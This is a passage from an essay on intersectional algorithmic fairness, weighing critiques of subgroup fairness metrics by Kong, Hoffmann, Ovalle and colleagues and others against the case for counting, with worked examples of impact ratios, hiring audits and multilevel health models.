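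The first criticism applies more to repairs than to measurements. An auditor who reports that a program selected 25% of Black women and 50% of white women has not blamed anyone. Disparate impact law doesn't require a culprit either, although the plaintiff usually has to identify a particular practice. The third criticism is stronger. An auditor could count the pornographic results for "black girls" and "white girls", but equal numbers would be a poor goal, since they could be achieved by degrading white girls too.

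Hoffmann also points out that equal error rates can have unequal consequences, because people with time and money can more easily contest a wrong decision. Suppose a bank wrongly rejects 10% of the creditworthy applicants in each of two groups. If 60% of those wrongly rejected in one group get the decision reversed, but only 10% in the other, the final rates of wrongful rejection are 4% and 9%. The original metric would not capture this difference, but an auditor could measure it by following the applicants for longer. This part of the critique is a reason to measure more, and Hoffmann does not present the three limits as impossible to overcome.

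### Attributes, oppressions and parity

Kong objects that fairness metrics combine attributes, such as "Black" and "woman", whereas intersectionality is about how racism and sexism intersect. Kong illustrates this with the errors that Buolamwini and Gebru found for darker-skinned women. One explanation is that the usual face datasets contained mostly white men, but that leaves open why they did. Crowdworkers may have picked white and male faces because they unconsciously took them as typical of humans, and a mostly white and male team of engineers may not have noticed who was missing. The crowdworkers also had little power. Milagros Miceli and colleagues interviewed such workers in Argentina and Venezuela and found that they were underpaid and risked a ban from the platform if they did not follow instructions. Splitting the test data into finer subgroups would not reveal any of this.

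Kong's account of how the datasets came about is plausible but partly conjecture, and it does not show that subgroup figures distract people from causes. Buolamwini and Gebru's figures prompted the search for an explanation, and the companies they audited soon cut their error rates on the same photographs. Kong calls an exclusive focus on equal error rates a band-aid, and Face++'s poor results on later photographs are consistent with that criticism. In *Fairness Beyond the Algorithmic Frame*, Vethman, Smit and colleagues (2025) ask whether a Black woman whom the police had racially profiled would care about more equal errors if she had little chance to contest them.

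Kong's other objection is that parity is not the same as fairness. Suppose 30 white men and 3 Black women apply to a graduate programme in philosophy. An algorithm that admits a third of each group satisfies statistical parity. Kong thinks it may be fairer to admit two or even all three of the Black women, because they have had to overcome obstacles that the white men did not face:

| Black women admitted | White men admitted | Black women's share of those admitted | Lower rate ÷ higher rate |
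| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 of 3 | 10 of 30 | 9% | 1.00 |
| 2 of 3 | 10 of 30 | 17% | 0.50 |
| 3 of 3 | 10 of 30 | 23% | 0.33 |

The usual metric would give the first row a perfect score and count the other two as serious bias against white men. That makes it worse than incomplete for Kong's purposes, because using it would steer the department away from the outcome Kong prefers.

The example shows that equal selection rates preserve any imbalance among the applicants, but not quite that they preserve the imbalance in the profession. In a survey Kong cites, Black people of both sexes made up only 1.1% of philosophy PhDs, so a class that was 9% Black women would be a large change. A more realistic pool might have no Black women for the department to admit. Kong gives several reasons why so few apply, and an admissions algorithm can do little about some of them, such as the lack of Black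 women professors who could act as mentors and departments that do not take Black feminist thought seriously.

Kong's alternative is also numerical, since a department could set a target for Black women's share of its students and check its progress every year. The objection therefore applies to one formula and the baseline it assumes, and doesn't rule out other formulas. In the United States, the main obstacle to such a target is now legal, because the Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious university admissions in 2023.

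Kong calls removing disparities from an algorithm "weak" fairness, and using algorithms to reduce oppression "strong" fairness. Under strong fairness, for example, a court might use predictions of reoffending to decide whom to help with poverty or addiction, instead of whom to jail. Equal error rates would still matter, but a false positive would lead to an offer of unnecessary help instead of jail.

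### What thirty papers discuss

In *Factoring the Matrix of Domination*, Ovalle, Subramonian and colleagues (2023) examined how far fairness research engages with intersectionality beyond subgroups. They searched Google Scholar for "intersectionality machine learning", collected 75 relevant papers and kept the 30 that appeared in AI venues. They looked for six themes that the sociologists Patricia Hill Collins and Sirma Bilge consider central to intersectionality. For each theme, they wrote three or four questions and counted the theme as present if a paper answered at least one, even implicitly.

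| Theme | One of the questions | Papers with the theme |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Complexity | Do the authors consider combined social categories? | 97% |
| Social inequality | Do they acknowledge what their work implies for inequality? | 83% |
| Social justice | Is social justice their stated aim or motive? | 83% |
| Relationality | Do they discuss relationships between groups or structures? | 60% |
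| Social context | Do they name their own social context? | 57% |
| Power | Do they mention power? | 53% |

Only two of the 30 papers (7%) answered all three questions about relationality. The figure for power is low even though a single mention was enough to pass. One paper by Foulds and a colleague passed by referring to "systems of power and oppression" in its abstract, and did not discuss power again. Another paper created a variable for "intersectional fairness" by joining the columns for ethnicity and marital status.

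Of the 22 papers that cited scholarship on intersectionality, 64% discussed power, compared with 25% of the other eight. Reading the scholarship may have changed how researchers worked, or researchers who were already interested in power may have been more likely to read it.

The sample is small and includes critics such as Kong as well as people who design metrics, so the averages probably make the designers look better than they are. Three people coded 11 of the papers and agreed about 83% of the time, but some of the other 19 had only one coder. At least one of the breakdowns is unreliable. Ovalle and colleagues report that no engineering paper engaged with power, inequality, context or relationality, but they classify 11 papers as engineering, including one that mentions power in its abstract. Their claim seems to cover only papers classified solely as engineering, and there was just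 one.

Vethman and colleagues came to a similar conclusion with a larger sample. They found 268 papers mentioning intersectionality from two AI ethics conferences, and judged that 63 of them (24%) took the broader approach that Collins and Bilge describe. They judged most of the papers from titles and abstracts, so they may have missed some that took this approach.

Both reviews are good evidence that many researchers use "intersectional" to mean "for combined subgroups", but weaker evidence that the resulting methods are useless for social justice. A paper on estimating error rates for small groups might never mention social power and still help a plaintiff prove her case. Ovalle and colleagues say they do not reject subgroup fairness outright. They also used percentages to support their own argument, and admit they did so partly because they had to in order to get published.

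### The case for counting

Percentages made Ovalle and colleagues' criticism easier to test, since anyone who doubts it can recode the same 30 papers. Defenders of fairness metrics can make the same argument about hiring. An impact ratio of 0.42 for Black women shows a disparity that the employer could otherwise deny, though it does not explain why the program rejected them.

Crenshaw's treatment of *Moore* supports this defence, because she objected to the court's refusal of statistics, not its use of them. Using numbers also requires people to say what they mean. "Greater than the sum" is compatible with almost any set of selection rates until someone specifies what they are adding, as the earlier comparison of differences and ratios showed.

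Social scientists have used statistics to study intersectionality for decades. The sociologist Leslie McCall's *The Complexity of Intersectionality* (2005) distinguishes three ways of dealing with categories. Some scholars reject fixed categories because they think these misrepresent people's lives. Others study one neglected group closely, as Crenshaw did with Black women. McCall preferred to adopt existing categories provisionally and measure the inequalities between many groups.

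In her research on wages in US cities, McCall found that the pattern of inequality depended on the local economy. A city could have a relatively large gap between women and men but smaller gaps by race and class, or the reverse. This is evidence against the view that statistics can only describe identities, because McCall compared labour markets, which are among the structures critics want researchers to examine.

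Epidemiologists have applied a similar approach to far more groups. In a multilevel model of health inequality, each combination of attributes forms a stratum, and the model has four parts:

outcome = overall average + separate effects of each attribute + deviation of the stratum + individual difference

The researcher first measures how much the strata differ when the model leaves out the separate effects, then adds those effects and measures how much of the difference remains. Suppose the variance is 10 between strata and 90 among people within them, so strata account for 10% of the total. If the variance between strata falls to 1 once the model includes the separate effects, then those effects, added together, explain 90% of the original variance between strata.

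Clare Evans and colleagues used such a model in 2018 to study body mass index among nearly 33,000 US adults, divided into 384 strata by gender, race, income, education and age. Studies of this type have usually found that the separate effects explain most of the differences between strata, and that people within a stratum differ from each other much more than the strata do.

These findings count against reading "greater than the sum" as a general prediction about averages. They weaken Crenshaw's argument less, because she also counted harm that is only the sum of separate effects. The calculation can also hide exceptions. If one of the 384 strata had an average body mass index five points above the additive prediction, and all the others matched it exactly, the remaining variance would be 25 ÷ 384, or about 0.07. If the total variance between strata were 10, separate effects would account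 for more than 99% of it in the model. A researcher would have to look at the estimate for that stratum to notice the exception.

Critics can accept all of this and still object to how developers use metrics. McCall treated wage gaps as facts to be explained, whereas a developer who adjusts a program until its ratio reaches 0.8 may consider the job done. Vethman and colleagues think Buolamwini and Gebru's error rates were valuable as a sign that racism and sexism had affected face datasets, but they note that the same researchers later warned against using such measurements to certify that a product is free of bias.

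### Metrics within a wider inquiry

*Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness* (Green, 2022) proposes a way to decide when a metric is enough. Green calls equal treatment at the moment of decision "formal" fairness, and efforts to reduce social hierarchies before and after that moment "substantive" fairness. In Green's proposal, someone worried about a decision process first asks whether the disparities in the data reflect a social hierarchy and whether the decisions make that hierarchy worse. If the answer to both is no, the usual metrics are appropriate.

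Otherwise Green recommends reforms to reduce the disparities that feed into the decision and the harm to people who do badly in it. People should ask whether an algorithm could help with these reforms only after choosing them.

Green's main example is the decision to jail or release defendants before trial. Because past and present discrimination has left Black defendants with a higher average risk of reoffending, even a perfectly accurate program would recommend jailing a larger share of them, while satisfying both calibration and equal error rates. Green would instead try to lower the risk through better access to education, welfare and housing, and would jail fewer people whatever their risk. Several US jurisdictions have stopped seeking pretrial detention for misdemeanours and non-violent felonies, and observed no increase in reoffending.

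Green is a little optimistic in describing this as an escape from the conflict between calibration and equal error rates. The reforms lower the stakes and might eventually remove the conflict, but a court that has to choose a program this year will still face it. Most of the reforms would also have to come from legislatures.

The approach works well on *DeGraffenreid*. A formal test of the layoffs would have shown that General Motors applied the same seniority rule to everyone, whereas asking Green's first question would have drawn attention to the company's earlier hiring record. One reform, close to what the plaintiffs wanted, would have been to give the Black women who were laid off the seniority they would have had without discrimination. Another would have been to make a recession less harmful to the newest workers, for example by cutting everyone's hours instead of laying people off.

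### Ten requirements for a hiring audit

Mirsch, Wegner and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Substantive Intersectional Algorithmic Fairness*, extend Green's approach with ten "desiderata", which they describe as minimum requirements. Applied to a hiring program, these might work as follows:

| Requirement | Possible change to the audit | What an outsider could check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Question the neutrality of the process | Ask which skills a CV leaves out | Whether the auditor asked |
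| State one's own position | Publish the auditors' backgrounds and assumptions | Whether a statement exists |
| Name oppression, not just "bias" | Discuss racism and sexism as causes | The wording of the report |
| Question the categories | Record who chose them, and let applicants describe themselves | The documentation |
| Do not rank oppressions | Choose groups by history and setting, not by sample size | The reasons for the choice |
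| Map power | List who ordered the program, who profits and who bears the risk | Whether the list is complete |
| Expect small changes to matter | Try other cutoffs and follow applicants over time | The results |
| Match purpose to context and effects | Consider not using the program | The decision and the reasons for it |
| Examine privilege | Remove features that favour advantaged applicants | The change in selection rates |
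| Use algorithms to advance justice | Search past decisions for unfair practices | What the employer did with the findings |

The requirement to question neutrality would probably do the most to change what an auditor looks for. Mirsch and colleagues give the example of a Black woman who has learned conflict resolution through dealing with racism or informally caring for others. She may not think of this as a professional skill, and an employer may not recognise it if she does. If the program never receives this information, an auditor cannot tell from comparing its decisions that the skill was left out.

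Examining privilege is easier to turn into a test. Suppose the program that screened 1,000 applicants gives extra points for a career without gaps, and an auditor reruns it without that rule. If Black women's selection rate rises from 25% to 40% and white men's falls from 50% to 46%, the gap between them shrinks from 25 percentage points to 6. The rule would then account for most of white men's lead, and the employer would have to explain why the job requires an unbroken career. This test compares selection rates, as an ordinary audit does, but uses them to identify what helped the successful applicants.

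Two of the requirements need more work. Mirsch and colleagues say that an auditor should not weigh or order oppressions, but also that she should begin with the people whom existing data exclude most. They explain that starting there does not imply that one form of oppression is more fundamental than another. But an auditor who can study only three groups still has to put some groups ahead of others.

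The other is the advice on when not to use a program. Mirsch and colleagues treat this as a necessary option when the foreseeable harms come mainly from structural conditions that the program cannot fix. Taken literally, this could rule out most hiring software, and most human recruiters too, because unequal schooling and past discrimination affect almost every applicant pool. Suppose a program selected 25% of Black women and 50% of white men, while the company's recruiters selected 15% and 50%. Dropping the program would make things worse for Black women unless the employer also changed how its recruiters worked. This comparison requires a metric, so an employer may need one even to decide against using a program.

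Outsiders can only partly check whether organisations meet the requirements. They can confirm that an employer published a statement about its auditors' positions, but the employer may copy it from one report to the next as a formality. An impact ratio is harder to fake if an independent auditor has the data. Mirsch and colleagues leave to future research whether organisations can meet the requirements in practice, and expect that doing so will often be complex and costly.

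Vethman and colleagues have some evidence on how practitioners would react. Their recommendations, drawn from 63 selected papers, included paying affected communities for their advice and asking whether AI suits the problem at all. They discussed these with 27 people in AI development or research teams at a Dutch research institute. Some participants said project funding could make an AI solution a goal in its own right. Others feared getting unfamiliar ideas wrong and wanted to know the tasks and their order in advance, ideally from a checklist.

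Green, Ovalle and colleagues, and Mirsch and colleagues all warn against treating their questions as a checklist, because an auditor who works through a fixed list may miss what is peculiar to the case. That is a good reason for researchers but a less satisfactory one for a regulator, who has to treat employers consistently and defend decisions in court. A reasonable compromise would be to require records of matters such as who chose the categories and why the employer rejected alternatives to the program, and leave the quality of the reasoning open to challenge.

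### Crenshaw's later view

A few years before the first intersectional fairness metrics, Crenshaw published *Toward a Field of Intersectionality Studies* with the legal scholar Sumi Cho and McCall (Cho, Crenshaw and McCall, 2013). They describe three overlapping kinds of work on intersectionality: applied research, debates about theory and method, and political action. Their examples of applied research include studies of how race and gender interact with class in the labour market. They do not think intersectionality needs a grand theory or a standardised methodology.

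This leaves room for statistics, as one might expect with McCall as a co-author. But Cho and colleagues also write that in 1989 Crenshaw wanted more than legal reforms to include more kinds of plaintiff. She combined those reforms with "a more radical critique of law", arguing that the law reduced complicated relationships of power to one-dimensional ideas of discrimination. In a passage that Kong quotes, Cho and colleagues say that an analysis is intersectional because of how it treats sameness, difference and their "relation to power", whether or not it uses the word.

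By this standard, requiring fourteen impact ratios is a worthwhile reform but not yet an intersectional analysis. An auditor could turn the ratios into one by asking why they differ and who decided what the program would reward. A historian could also write an intersectional analysis without calculating any ratios. The article therefore gives little support to the view that numbers are incompatible with intersectionality, or that a table of subgroups is all it requires.

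### What a formula can carry

The critics want several different things from a critical analysis, and formulas are better at some of them than others.

Freeman, Hoffmann and Kong want intersectional analysis to identify causes. A formula can help when those causes show up in the data. Rerunning the hiring program without its rule on career gaps shows how much that rule contributes to the disparity, and McCall's comparison of cities connects wage gaps to local economies. But a researcher has to suspect a cause before she can include it in a model. Rerunning the program would not show why Black women had more career gaps, and an employer could look no further than the rule because the rest of the explanation lies outside the company.

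McCall's first group of scholars, along with Mirsch and colleagues, want to challenge the categories. Formulas have to start with some categories, but their results can give us reason to distrust those categories. If strata account for only 10% of the variation in a health study, that is evidence that a person's race, sex and income reveal little about their health. Separate results for Hmong and Japanese Americans could show that "Asian" is too broad a category for an audit. Neither calculation can reveal a group that nobody recorded, such as the nonbinary travellers at the airport.

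Ovalle et al. and Vethman et al. hold that critical work should also shift power towards the people an algorithm affects. A formula cannot do this, because an employer's lawyers or a rejected applicant can use the same impact ratio. The outcome depends on who can get the data, publish the results and stop the program. Vethman et al. describe a project in which researchers worked with activists to design datasets and models for monitoring the killing of women. Official records were incomplete, so counting the deaths gave the activists evidence that governments had failed to collect. The activists would probably have gained much less if a government agency had built the same model and kept the results to itself.

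The remaining demand is for a remedy, and formulas are more useful here than the critics tend to allow. A threshold can trigger a duty to act, and a later measurement can show whether the action worked. New York's rule uses a ratio but imposes no duty to act on it. A formula can also express remedies that go beyond parity, including Kong's proposal to admit a larger share of Black women than of white men. It cannot settle which remedy is just, because an employer could raise Black women's impact ratio either by selecting more of them or by rejecting more of everyone else.
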